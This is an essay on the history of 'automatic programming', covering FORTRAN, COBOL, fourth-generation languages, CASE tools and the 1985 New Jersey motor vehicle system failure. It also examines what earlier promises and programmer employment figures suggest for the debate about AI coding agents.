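# Compilers, COBOL and fourth-generation languages as precedents for AI coding

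## "Automatic programming" in the 1950s: FORTRAN and COBOL

Computer specialists of the 1950s used the term "automatic programming" for any system in which the computer did part of the work of preparing a program. The best-known results are FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957 for scientific calculation, and COBOL, which a committee of manufacturers and government agencies designed in 1959 for business records. People now cite both languages in debates about AI coding agents, systems that take a request in ordinary language and then write, run and correct the code with little supervision. Some argue that today's programmers need not worry, because people have announced the end of programming before and the number of programmers kept growing. How reassuring this is depends on what the sellers of the earlier tools promised. Retellings tend to blur the differences between promising that a task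 will disappear, that employers will need fewer programmers, and that other people will write the programs.

### From machine code to compilers

A computer carries out only its own machine code, which on most machines is a string of binary digits. In her survey *Programming Languages*, Jean Sammet, who had helped design COBOL, gives the example of a 36-digit instruction to fetch the contents of storage location 64 into the accumulator, the register where arithmetic happens. Programmers soon replaced the digits for the operation with a short mnemonic, CLA, and wrote the address as an ordinary number. But adding or removing a single instruction could make most of the other addresses in the program wrong. Assembly language solved this by letting programmers name the location, as in CLA TEMP for a temperature. They still had to spell out the machine's steps one at a time.

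A high-level language loosens that tie. In FORTRAN a programmer could write

`A = B + C*D`

where the asterisk stands for multiplication. Sammet shows the kind of assembly code that this one line replaces:

| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| CLA C | Loads C into the accumulator |
| MPY D | Multiplies it by D |
| ADD B | Adds B |
| STO A | Stores the result as A |

A compiler is a program that does this translation for all of the code before any of it runs. An interpreter also accepts a more convenient language, but it translates and executes the code piece by piece, so it has to repeat the translation each time through a loop.

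In the 1950s, people divided the work of solving a problem by computer more finely than we usually do now. IBM's *Preliminary Report* on FORTRAN, dated November 1954, lists four stages: analysis and programming, coding, debugging, and the machine's solution of the problem. Analysis and programming meant understanding the problem and planning a method. Coding meant turning that finished plan into machine instructions, and debugging meant finding out why the instructions did not work. A claim to eliminate coding was therefore much narrower than it sounds today.

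### What the phrase covered in 1954

John Backus (1981), who led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, warned in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that later readers would struggle to grasp what "automatic programming" meant to programmers in 1954, before FORTRAN existed. Many used it simply to mean writing with mnemonic codes and symbolic addresses, as in an assembler, while others meant pulling ready-made subroutines from a library. The most popular systems were interpreters that made the computer behave like a different, more convenient one. Sammet records that once people saw that writing the statements was only one part of the work, they began to call that part "automatic coding". But people kept using the broader phrase for each new, higher level of language, a habit that the software engineer David Parnas mocked in the 1980s.

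The most elaborate system called a compiler was A-2, from Grace Hopper's group at Remington Rand, the maker of the UNIVAC computer. It was a compiler in the sense that it collected existing subroutines into a program. Programmers had been copying subroutines for functions such as sines from each other's notebooks and adjusting the addresses by hand. Hopper (1978) told a conference of language designers in *Keynote Address* that programmers were lousy adders and lousy copyists, so she had the machine do both jobs. Her first version, A-0, was running by May 1952. A-2 added a shorter code, with twelve characters to an instruction, so that "add x to y to give z" became ADD 00X 00Y 00Z. Hopper wanted to speed up the preparation of programs because programmers had not kept pace with the machines. The wartime Mark I had done three additions a second, and UNIVAC I did three thousand.

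DuPont tried A-2 first, and the Army Map Service and the Census Bureau followed. Backus, however, described the A-2 of early 1954 as largely a "subroutine-fixer" whose input was clumsier than that of most rival interpreters.

All these systems, by his account, slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, usually because early computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the computer's version of scientific notation. Every such operation called a slow subroutine, and the systems spent most of their running time there. They could handle loops and addresses crudely without anyone noticing, since the arithmetic took so much longer. Then IBM announced the 704, which did floating-point arithmetic in hardware about ten times faster. The interpreters no longer had a purpose, and any waste in an automatically produced program would now be noticeable.

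Programmers had reasons to doubt automatic programming. They had used the slow systems, and they knew from their own work how much ingenuity went into a tight loop. They had also heard promoters claim almost human powers of understanding for systems that turned out to perform clerical chores awkwardly. Backus also suspected a less respectable motive. His earlier memoir, *Programming in America in the 1950s*, describes a "priesthood" of programmers who welcomed small mechanical aids for their own drudgery but were hostile to any plan to open programming to more people. His main example is the algebraic compiler that Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954, which accepted something close to ordinary algebra but was ignored by the profession. Backus was not a neutral witness, since he spent those years trying to persuade the same programmers to use his own compiler.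 Laning and Zierler's system also ran programs about ten times slower than hand coding, partly because the first version had to fit a machine with only 1,024 storage cells, and that was a good objection for users paying for machine time.

### What IBM promised for FORTRAN

Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953 on economic grounds. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. With half the budget going to programmers and up to another quarter to machine time for debugging, programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running the centre. That share would rise as computers got cheaper.

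The *Preliminary Report* breaks down the average dollar spent on solving a problem by computer. Less than 25 cents went on analysis and programming, more than 25 cents on the people who coded and debugged, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents on the run that produced the answer. IBM wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and that customers should therefore be able to solve problems for less than half the cost. The saving follows from the breakdown, in which coding and debugging account for a little over half the dollar. IBM also expected a given machine to do almost twice as much useful work, since it would no longer lose half its time to debugging.

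The report also says FORTRAN would open the 704 to a much wider range of users, who would need less training because the system already contained so much of what a coder had to know. Backus later confirmed that his team wanted engineers and scientists to be able to write programs themselves. IBM did not promise to eliminate programmers, and the report does not say that a computer centre would need fewer of them, though a manager who read that the cost of solving a problem would halve could easily have drawn that conclusion.

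Backus and his colleagues believed that customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written code, so they treated the language as the easy part and put their effort into the compiler. One section of the compiler analysed loops, so that a program could step from one element of a table to the next with a single addition instead of working out each address from scratch. Another estimated how often each part of the program would run, and a third used those estimates to allocate the 704's three index registers. The code the compiler produced sometimes surprised its builders. They had told customers to expect the compiler in about six months, but it took until April 1957.

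### What FORTRAN delivered

Programmers still had to debug their FORTRAN programs. One of the first copies of the compiler reached a Westinghouse laboratory in April 1957 with no label or instructions. The staff guessed what it was and fed it a test program, and the compiler printed a message about a missing comma. After they dealt with that, the program produced 28 pages of correct results with a few layout errors. Backus later called his team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. They had expected so little of it that the first release was weak at catching syntax errors. Sammet adds a difficulty not foreseen in the *Preliminary Report*, which is that users who had never learned machine code could be worse off than assembly programmers when a program failed, if the system gave them only a printout of the machine's memory.

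The results were much better on cost and adoption. Some eighteen months after the release, Backus's 1958 conference paper *Automatic Programming* reported a survey of 26 installations with a 704. More than half of them used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. About 60 installations had the system by then, and recent reports suggested that FORTRAN was producing more than half of their machine instructions. Each FORTRAN statement yielded seven instructions on average, and the finished programs ran at about the speed of hand-coded ones, which the profession had declared impossible four years earlier.

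The paper also puts the cost of a debugged instruction with FORTRAN at about one quarter of the cost in assembly language. This figure deserves more caution than the others because IBM was reporting on its own product and most installations could not say accurately what their programming cost. The figure comes from the records of a single firm, the Service Bureau Corporation, which was itself an IBM subsidiary, but the firm did a lot of contract programming and kept careful accounts of both people's time and machine time. A FORTRAN program was also about as long in machine instructions as a hand-written one for the same job, so cost per instruction is a fair basis for comparison.

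A short formula gives the effect of a fourfold gain in one part of the work on the cost of the whole. Set the total cost of solving a problem at 1, and let *s* be the automated share, the fraction of that cost which the tool speeds up. If the tool makes that part *k* times cheaper, the part now costs *s*/*k*, the rest still costs 1 − *s*, and the difference from the old total is

saving = *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

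Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up between one half and three quarters of the total cost when programmers worked in assembly language. Cutting that part of the cost to a quarter would save between 37.5% and 56% of the total.

| Automated share *s* | Saving at *k* = 4 | Saving at *k* = 10 | Saving if the automated part became free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37.5% | 45% | 50% |
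| 3/4 | 56% | 67.5% | 75% |

A fourfold gain therefore more than halves the total cost only if coding and debugging make up more than two thirds of it. In IBM's 1954 breakdown they made up a little over half, so the saving would have been nearer 38%. IBM had in effect calculated the last column, which assumes that the automated part costs nothing. Returns also fall off quickly. Going from a fourfold to a tenfold gain adds between 7.5 and about 11 percentage points to the saving, and no improvement in the tool can save more than *s*, because analysis and the final run still cost as much as before.

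The 1958 paper gives costs per instruction and shares of usage, but doesn't count the programmers dismissed or hired, or the engineers who had begun to write their own programs. A centre that could solve a problem for half the money could cut its staff or solve twice as many problems, and the formula doesn't predict which.

### COBOL and the case for English

In the same paper, Backus conceded that the existing languages for business computing were often too rigid, and that fast programs were even more important there than in science and harder to achieve. Hopper saw a different obstacle, the lack of a shared notation. Mathematicians already had one, in which "SIN" meant the same thing in Berlin and Tokyo, but the people who ran payrolls and inventories did not, and in her experience few of them were at ease with symbols. Her group reviewed more than 500 data-processing programs and found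 about 30 verbs that seemed to cover what people were doing. In December 1953 she proposed to her management that business programs be written as English statements.

Hopper was told that computers could not understand English. She answered that she did not expect a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. To prove it, her group built a pilot compiler that could handle no more than 20 statements, and invited the managers to watch it run a program for pricing an inventory. Then, to show how little English mattered, the group replaced the English words with French ones, and then with German ones. The managers could not accept that an American computer built in Philadelphia might run a program written in German, and it took four months to calm them down. This work led to the full system, FLOW-MATIC. Hopper concluded from the French and German versions that if one can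 exchange all the words and change nothing, FLOW-MATIC was "never anything but a code".

By 1959 large customers wanted one business language for all makes of computer. Charles Phillips of the Department of Defense called a meeting at the Pentagon on May 28 and 29, and about forty people came from manufacturers, government installations and other users. They agreed that a common language was desirable and feasible. A committee of six manufacturers and two government agencies was told to study what was right and wrong with the existing compilers, but it gave itself three months to design a language. Sammet, who sat on the committee, writes that FLOW-MATIC was the only business language anyone had practical experience with, and it became a major source for COBOL. Howard Bromberg, a programmer, had so little faith in the outcome that he made a tombstone for the language, according to the Computer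 History Museum's *What Happened on May 28th*. The government published the specifications in April 1960. That December Remington Rand and RCA exchanged COBOL programs and ran them on each other's machines with few changes, which was early evidence that a common language could work.

A few lines written for illustration give the flavour of COBOL:

```
READ ORDER-FILE AT END GO TO CLOSING-ROUTINE.
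IF QUANTITY-ORDERED IS GREATER THAN QUANTITY-IN-STOCK
    GO TO BACK-ORDER.
SUBTRACT QUANTITY-ORDERED FROM QUANTITY-IN-STOCK.
```

COBOL's designers meant managers to read programs and inexperienced programmers to write them, though popular accounts sometimes have managers writing them too. Sammet's book names two intended kinds of user: relative beginners, who would find the language natural, and essentially anybody who had not written the program in question, including supervisors and management, who could use the text as documentation. She repeated the point in her 1978 history of the language, in a passage reproduced in XPUB's *Materials*, an online collection of excerpts. Professional programmers were the lowest priority, and many of them disliked having to write so much. In England, a system called Rapidwrite let them write in shorthand, which the computer expanded into the official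 wordy version for everyone else.

Others hoped for more. Hopper spoke of serving "plain, ordinary people" with problems to solve, some of them engineers and some in business. Charles Katz, who had worked on Hopper's MATH-MATIC compiler, went further in an October 1959 talk. HOPL's *COBOL*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reprints part of it. Katz described the old-style programmer as a delicate piece of equipment that worked too slowly and cost too much to run, and said that few of the old model were still in production. He argued that the number of computers was growing much faster than the supply of new programmers, and that a growing class of "nonprogrammer" users knew their own problems and wanted answers. This comes close to a promise that other people would write the programs. Yet in the same talk Katz called it absurd to think that common languages would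 solve all computing problems, and said that people could not yet state a problem to a computer and leave it to find the method.

Later writers usually conclude that executives could not follow COBOL programs, and the designers left very little evidence to the contrary. Sammet admitted in 1978 that they had put most of their effort into making the language easy to read, yet "never provided any criteria or tests for readability". The closest to favourable evidence comes from the Air Force's Air Materiel Command, which had modelled its own English-like language, AIMACO, on FLOW-MATIC. One of AIMACO's aims was to improve communication between management and programmers. In an account that HOPL also reprints, John Jones, who had directed the project, claimed "at least some progress" towards that aim and four others, but did not say how anyone had judged it.

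The COBOL lines above suggest where the trouble lay. Each sentence is clear by itself, but a reader who wants to know what happens to a customer's order has to follow BACK-ORDER and CLOSING-ROUTINE through the rest of the program and keep track of the conditions that led there. That takes a programmer's skill, whatever words the language uses. Good names help, but COBOL did not require them. Sammet's book reprints a sample program from a 1965 IBM manual in which one step tests whether FIELD-FF equals FIELD-EE.

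## Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools in the 1980s

By the early 1980s COBOL was the usual language of business computing, and companies wanted far more programs than their staff could write. EDP Analyzer's *Replacing Old Applications* (1983), an issue of a monthly for computing managers, described executives who had perhaps two years of new work queued and hundreds or thousands of old programs they would have loved to replace.

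*A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages* (Corcoran and Macmillan, 1982), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives an example of what the queue meant for users. A manager who cannot program needs a report on marketing failures for tomorrow's board meeting, but the data-processing department has no free slot for two years. If the manager has enough influence to jump the queue, someone has to drop another project to write the program. The analysts in the example say they never make progress on important work because small urgent jobs keep interrupting it. Corcoran and Macmillan also repeated an estimate that industry would soon need as many programmers as California had people, then about 24 million.

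### Too few programmers, or none at all

In *Application development without programmers*, the consultant James Martin (1982) proposed a remedy for a shortage of programmers. Computers had become cheaper than people, and there were fewer and fewer programmers for each machine, so he argued that companies would have to put many computers to work at least partly without programmers. Analysts and the people who wanted the results would do more of the work themselves, using fourth-generation languages (4GLs), in which users state the result they want and leave much of the procedure to the system.

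This was a promise that people other than programmers would write programs, which did not imply that companies would employ fewer programmers. Corcoran and Macmillan expected that if users took over the simple, repetitive jobs, programmers could get on with the complex ones.

Some sellers made stronger claims. The Last One, a British product of 1981, asked its user a series of questions and then generated a program in BASIC, a simple language popular on small computers. The name meant that this was the last program anyone would need to write, since it could generate all the others, but people continued to write programs after its release.

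### How a 4GL works

EDP Analyzer (1975) predicted that programming languages would become largely "nonprocedural", meaning that the user specifies what the computer should do, not how. The first products to come close grew out of report generators, which turned a short description into a printed report. *An Analysis of Application Generators* (Horowitz, Kemper and Narasimhan, 1983) examined five of their successors, including FOCUS, RAMIS and NOMAD. These typically combined a database with a report language and a graphics package, and some added statistics or financial modelling.

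Horowitz and colleagues made up a generic language from the common features. In a syntax close to theirs, a request for unit sales by region might look like this:

```
report
  file SALES
  list
    by REGION
    across YEAR
    sum(UNITS)
    columntotal
  where YEAR in 1981..1982
end report
```

The system prints a table with a row for each region, a column for each year and totals at the bottom. A COBOL programmer could produce the same table as follows:

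1. Describe the layout of the sales file field by field, and the layout of each kind of line on the printed page.
2. Sort the file by region, open it and set all the totals to zero.
3. Read a record and compare its region with the previous one. If the region has changed, print the line for the finished region, add its figures to the grand totals and reset the regional totals.
4. Check whether the sale falls in 1981 or 1982 and, if so, add its units to the total for that year.
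5. Start a new page with fresh headings whenever the current page is full.
6. Go back for the next record until the file runs out.
7. Print the last region, which is easy to forget because no change of region triggers it, and then the grand totals.

Horowitz and colleagues single out two things the 4GL user no longer has to write, the loop over the records and the path by which the program finds each piece of data. The request is short partly because a database administrator has already defined the SALES file, declared that UNITS is a number, and supplied the column headings.

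A short program can also be wrong. To show that their language could handle more complicated calculations, Horowitz and colleagues wrote an example meant to compare profits with and without a 10% discount on sales of more than 200 units. The program as printed instead charges full price for those sales and discounts smaller ones. The program is valid and prints a tidy table, so a manager who had written it would have no obvious reason to doubt the figures. It also contains an if-then-else instruction much like COBOL's, which shows that users of a nonprocedural language still had to write some procedural code.

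Less procedural languages were not always easier to use, either. *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language* (Welty and Stemple, 1981) reports two experiments in which subjects wrote database queries in SQL or in TABLET, a similar language that makes the user spell out more of the steps. Subjects did better with TABLET on complex queries. Both were query languages unlike COBOL, so the result does not contradict the saving in the sales report, but it casts doubt on the idea that removing steps always makes a language easier for beginners.

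### CASE tools, from diagrams to code

While 4GLs mostly shortened programming and testing, CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools began with the earlier work of analysis and design. INPUT (1986), a market research firm, said that systems developers already had the most automated job in the office, and rejected the popular remark of the time that they had automated everyone's work except their own.

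The early CASE tools were largely drawing programs that kept a dictionary of everything in the diagrams. An analyst drew boxes for customers, orders and products, and lines for the relations between them. The tool could then use the dictionary to flag inconsistencies, such as an order form that included a delivery date when no file had a field for it. Later products, such as Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility, also generated code. If the diagram shows that one customer can have many orders, a generator can create the database tables and a routine that stops a clerk from deleting a customer who still has outstanding orders. The analyst still has to find out what the company wants to happen to those orders and state it precisely enough for the generator.

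Many of the companies that bought CASE tools hardly used them. According to a much-repeated figure from Chris Kemerer's 1992 article on the CASE learning curve, a year after introduction nobody was using 70% of the tools, a single group was using another 25%, and the remaining 5% were in wide use but not to capacity. Juhani Iivari was still asking in the title of a 1996 paper why people did not use them. These findings suggest poor take-up, but they don't measure productivity. A tool may go unused because it doesn't help, or because it takes months to learn and the staff have a deadline.

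### How much a faster language could save

For 4GLs there is at least a clear estimate of the possible saving, in INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985). INPUT accepted the usual claim that a 4GL cut development time to a fifth. But it put programming and testing at only about 15% of a system's life-cycle cost, which covers everything from the first requirements to the end of maintenance. In the formula from the FORTRAN example, the automated share *s* is 0.15 and the speed-up *k* is 5:

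saving = 0.15 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.12, or 12%

A tool that did all the programming and testing for free would have saved 15%. INPUT thought a saving of 12% might be significant, but not enough to displace established languages.

In 1954, IBM had put coding and debugging at a little over half the cost of solving a problem. Its figure differs from INPUT's mostly because the two firms counted different costs. Once a scientist has the answer to a problem, the job may be over. Programmers have to update a payroll system for every change in tax law and company policy for as long as the company uses it, and INPUT, which counted costs over the whole life cycle, put maintenance at about 60% of the total.

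So the size of the saving depends heavily on what a 4GL does to maintenance, as a little more arithmetic on INPUT's figures shows:

| Effect of the 4GL on maintenance cost | Effect on life-cycle cost |
|---|---|
| Falls by a third | Falls by 32% |
| No change | Falls by 12% |
| Rises by a fifth | No change |

Horowitz and colleagues expected maintenance to get easier because programmers would be changing a short specification instead of a long program. INPUT thought the 4GLs of the day did little for maintenance, and could make it worse if people skimped on analysis in the rush to get something running. Neither gave measurements. INPUT called its 15% figure "well known" and presented its 60% figure as something everyone knew, so the 12% is best taken as a rough guide to how small the gain could be.

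### The New Jersey motor vehicle system

As INPUT was finishing its report, a large 4GL project failed publicly. New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles had given the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse a $6.5 million contract for a computer system to handle licences, registrations, traffic violations and payments. Price Waterhouse wrote it in IDEAL, a 4GL from Applied Data Research (ADR), and justified the choice by citing expected productivity gains in coding and testing.

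The system was planned for 1,000 terminals, but by INPUT's account it failed at 200. Responses that should have taken three to five seconds took more than five minutes, and the staff could not keep up with each day's work even on overtime. Drivers who had registered their cars appeared in the records as unregistered, so the state had to stop its police from citing people for failing to register. The system also assigned many police cars to the wrong town.

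Witnesses at the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985) disagreed about who had known what. Robert Meybohm, a state computing official, testified that his technicians had tried IDEAL in the spring of 1984 and found that it used too much of the computer's capacity for a given task. He told Price Waterhouse that the product was not mature enough for a data centre that also had to serve the state police 24 hours a day. He recalled Price Waterhouse replying that it was a prudent risk because new versions of the software would arrive before the system went live.

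In the autumn, when Price Waterhouse had finished about half the programming, someone from ADR remarked at a meeting that IDEAL might respond slowly with many terminals connected. Price Waterhouse then tested the system with 40 terminals, and later with 70, 110 and about 150. In at least one test the system handled nearly as many transactions as the firm expected in real use. John Singel, the firm's technical adviser, admitted to the committee that they had been "a bit fooled". IDEAL turned out to be much more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions, so a good result with 150 busy terminals did not reliably show how it would perform with 1,000.

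Joseph Farrelly, ADR's director of research and development, defended IDEAL, saying that more than 600 clients had installed it and that it was the right choice for most of the New Jersey system. He also said that, from late September 1984, ADR had advised Price Waterhouse to write the busiest 10% to 20% of the programs in COBOL. Singel said that the firm had received no such advice apart from the remark about terminals. The earliest written version of the advice that Farrelly could point to was a February 1985 letter to the state's computing office, sent when the first part of the system was already running. INPUT, relying on press reports, wrote that ADR had warned against using IDEAL for the system at all, which is a stronger claim than Farrelly made under oath. INPUT also noted that ADR had previously advertised IDEAL as "a functional replacement for COBOL".

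By October 1985 about twenty Price Waterhouse staff were rewriting overnight processing programs in COBOL. Singel did not expect to convert them all. He said that six out of 100 such programs might account for 90% of the load on the machine. Speeding up the other 94 would gain little, and IDEAL was easier to maintain. This lends some support to Horowitz and colleagues on maintenance, though it comes from the firm that had chosen IDEAL.

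INPUT suspected that the slow responses at the terminals had more to do with the design of the database than with the language. The registration records were numerous but simple, and people used them in predictable ways. A relational database, which lets users combine data in ways that nobody planned for, would have made the system slower in return for flexibility the state didn't need. If that was the cause, rewriting the overnight programs in COBOL would leave the clerks waiting as long as before. INPUT conceded that no published information directly supported this diagnosis. It also blamed the consultants' inexperience and a client who thought he could buy a system without getting much involved. Meybohm's division, which would normally have run such a project, had lost it to the Division of Motor Vehicles.

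The failure is good evidence against treating a 4GL as a general replacement for COBOL, at least without serious testing at full scale. New Jersey accepted a slower language for a job in which speed mattered a lot, whereas Backus's team had put the speed of the finished programs first. But professionals wrote the New Jersey system, so the case is very little evidence about whether an accountant could use a 4GL to get a sales report.

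### Brooks and Parnas

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a more general reason for doubt in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties are working out exactly what a program must do, including all the exceptions, and keeping it consistent with the laws, customs and other systems around it. The accidental ones come from how people produce programs at the time, such as awkward notation or a long wait for each test run. In the sales report, writing the loop over the records is an accidental difficulty. Deciding which region gets the credit when a customer orders in one and takes delivery in another is an essential one, and someone has to do it whatever the programming language.

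Brooks argued that high-level languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, leaving less for later tools to remove. He predicted that no single development would, within a decade, bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity. By the savings formula, a tool that removes only accidental difficulty can cut the work to a tenth only if that difficulty makes up at least nine tenths of it, which Brooks did not believe. But he had no measurements of the split, and the limit does not apply to a tool that could also do some of the essential work.

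David Parnas wrote in 1985 that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. He was explaining why he did not trust the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed American missile shield. Horowitz and colleagues similarly pointed out that terms like "nonprocedural" are relative, since people had once thought of FORTRAN as a very high-level language. Corcoran and Macmillan described "nonprocedural" as a word that vendors had established for marketing. The sales pitches continued, and *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers*, a 2009 blog post, makes fun of a product that was supposed to let business analysts build applications ten times as fast without any programmers.

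### What lasted

Some of these tools did let people manage without a programmer, mostly for small jobs. INPUT found that the early users of 4GLs were mainly analysts, along with some accounting, clerical and managerial staff who wanted one-off reports and queries. Professional programmers were unimpressed, because they had seen personnel systems that produced wonderful reports but had no way to update the files. That may not have mattered to someone who only wanted the report.

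SQL, which IBM researchers had developed in the 1970s under the name SEQUEL, outlived most of its rivals. Corcoran and Macmillan's sample query asks for the hourly fees of lawyers who live in New Jersey, and with small changes in punctuation it would still work today:

```
SELECT HOUR_FEE
FROM LAWYERS
WHERE HOMESTATE = 'NEW JERSEY'
```

Analysts type SQL queries directly, and programmers embed them in software written in other languages.

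Spreadsheets reached many more people. The user types a formula into a cell, and the software recalculates the result whenever a figure changes. *98% of Developers can’t program a computer* (2026), a blog post on the software industry's long effort to reduce the need for programming, gives spreadsheets as an example of something that no longer seems like programming, and adds that the industry has not eliminated programmers. A manager who totals the year's sales by region in a spreadsheet probably doesn't think of it as writing a program. In 1982, the same job might have waited two years in the data-processing queue.

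## What happened to the number of programmers, 1960 to 2022

A year after the release of FORTRAN, Paschell and Willis (1958) wrote in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers*, a careers guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, that the country had several thousand programmers. In *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a later study for the same bureau, Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974) put the number for 1970 at 176,500. The occupation grew many times over as FORTRAN and COBOL spread, so anyone who had expected compilers to shrink it was wrong. People who cite this history often make the stronger claim that each new tool caused programming to expand, which is much harder to establish.

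### The counts

The longest consistent series covers everyone who works in information technology (IT), including managers, support staff and network administrators. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, a Census Bureau report, converted the older censuses to the 2010 list of occupations:

| Year | IT workers | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
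| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

The figures for 1960 are much rougher. *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006), a government table from Science and Engineering Indicators, lists 18,000 mathematicians and information technologists for that year, but it counts programmers with technicians in a separate group of 181,000 people.

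In an official forecast, Critchlow and colleagues expected 250,000 programmers by 1980, an increase of 42%. They thought the occupation would grow more slowly than before, partly because of simpler languages and packaged programs. They expected programmers and systems analysts together to grow by 49%. Beckhusen's total for IT workers rose by 74% over the same decade. The comparison only suggests that the forecast was too low, because the two groups don't match exactly.

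The number of IT workers grew most in the 1990s, when it more than doubled. Beckhusen attributes this growth to the technology boom, in which computing careers spread into new areas, not to any programming tool.

### Programmers and software developers

The trend in the number of people who write software depends on the job title. The figures below for 1990 and 2000 come from a U.S. Census Bureau comparison. Those for 2014 come from Beckhusen and from *Computer programmers (Legacy)*, a page on Data USA, which republishes official statistics.

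| Year | Computer programmers | Software engineers or developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 707,000 | 244,000 | 951,000 |
| 2000 | 663,000 | 719,000 | 1.38 million |
| 2014 | 439,000 | 1.1 million | about 1.5 million |

Together, the two occupations grew by 45% in the 1990s and more slowly after that. The first column alone could be read as a decline in programming since 1990, and the second alone as a boom.

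The 1990 census had no category for software engineers. It had two IT occupations, one for programmers and one for systems analysts and scientists, which the Census Bureau split into eight for 2000. To compare the two years, statisticians estimate what fraction of each old category belongs in each new one. In Beckhusen's example from the next revision, they estimate the number of network architects in 2000 by adding 26% of one old category to 2% of another. The Bureau's 1990 figure for software engineers, 244,181, is also an estimate of this sort, so it is less exact than it looks.

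By the 2010 definitions, programmers write and test code from specifications that software developers or others draw up, while developers analyse what users need and design the software. This resembles the 1950s distinction between coding and analysis. But the definitions overlap, since developers also write and test software and programmers may help analyse users' needs. In *How many programmers are there?*, a post on his website The Computer Boys, the historian Nathan Ensmenger suggests that some of the programmers who seem to vanish after 2000 had moved to another category. The number of people in the programmer category kept falling, to 428,000 in 2018, according to Data USA's *Computer programmers*, and to 298,000 by 2024. The first AI coding tools came out during this period.

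Relabelling probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Jobs that are mostly coding to someone else's specification may really have become rarer. Either way, the shrinking category is a poor measure of how much work there was for people who write software.

These counts can't be used to test the promise that people other than programmers would write the programs. The Census Bureau counts an accountant who builds a spreadsheet as an accountant. Critchlow and colleagues deliberately left out engineers, sales clerks and others who used a computer as a tool in their work. Job titles could be misleading even inside computer departments. At some small sites Critchlow and colleagues visited, the manager did all the programming and analysis, so a staff list would have shown no programmers.

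### How a labour-saving tool can add jobs

Suppose a tool lets programmers produce *A* times as much software in the same hours. Each program then takes 1/*A* of the labour it took before. If the price falls in proportion, buyers will want more programs. How many more depends on the demand elasticity *e*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Buyers take *A*^*e* times as many programs, and multiplying by the labour in each one gives

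employment after ÷ employment before = *A*^(*e* − 1)

If the tool doubles productivity and *e* is 1.5, buyers want 2.83 times as many programs. Each program takes half the labour, so employment rises by 41%. If *e* is 0.5, buyers want only 1.41 times as many and employment falls by 29%. If *e* is 1, employment stays the same.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Labour is the only cost, and competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving.
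- Wages stay the same. In the 1960s programmers were so scarce that their pay shot up, so some of the gain may have gone to them instead of their customers.
- Elasticity stays the same as the price falls, and nothing else changes demand.
- The tool helps people do the work and does not replace them altogether. If it did replace them, more demand for software would create no jobs for programmers.

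*A* also has to measure productivity across the whole job, not only the part the tool speeds up. INPUT's estimate that a 4GL saved 12% of life-cycle cost corresponds to an *A* of about 1.14. With the same two elasticities, employment would rise by 7% or fall by 6%. On that estimate, 4GLs could not have changed the number of programmers much.

The economist James Bessen used this kind of model to explain why mechanisation first created factory jobs and later destroyed them. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated how the elasticity of demand changed in three industries:

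| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people first buy a product for its most valuable uses. When cloth is expensive, a family buys a set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes and then curtains, but eventually they have all the cloth they want, and further price cuts add very little to sales. After that, each gain in productivity reduces employment. American mills weaving broad fabrics of cotton and man-made fibres had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes part of the later loss to imports.

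Bessen calls these elasticities "very rough". His curves fit the data closely, but a smooth curve is easy to fit to a series that moves in one direction for a century. Still, the pattern shows that a long rise in employment doesn't guarantee that the next improvement will add jobs. None of the three industries is software, and we can't infer the elasticity of demand for programs from that for cloth in 1810. The growth in programming jobs is consistent with a high elasticity, but also with a low one if something else was raising demand.

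### Cheaper computers

Computers became cheaper and more numerous after the 1950s. In early 1958, by Paschell and Willis's figures, the country had a little over 1,000 medium and large computer systems. Medium systems cost about $250,000 each and large ones more than $1 million. By the early 1970s there were more than 100,000 computers, and Critchlow and colleagues defined a minicomputer as one that cost less than $25,000. Annual sales of personal computers then rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million by 1990.

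Cheaper hardware can raise the demand for programmers even if programming gets no easier. In IBM's 1954 breakdown, machine time made up about half the cost of solving a problem. If machine time had become free and programmers had still taken as long over each problem, the cost of a solution would have halved. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers would then have wanted 41% more problems solved, which would have taken 41% more programmers. Cheaper hardware therefore adds jobs at any elasticity above zero, as long as employers don't use the cheap machine time to save on programmers, whereas a better language adds jobs only if the elasticity is above 1.

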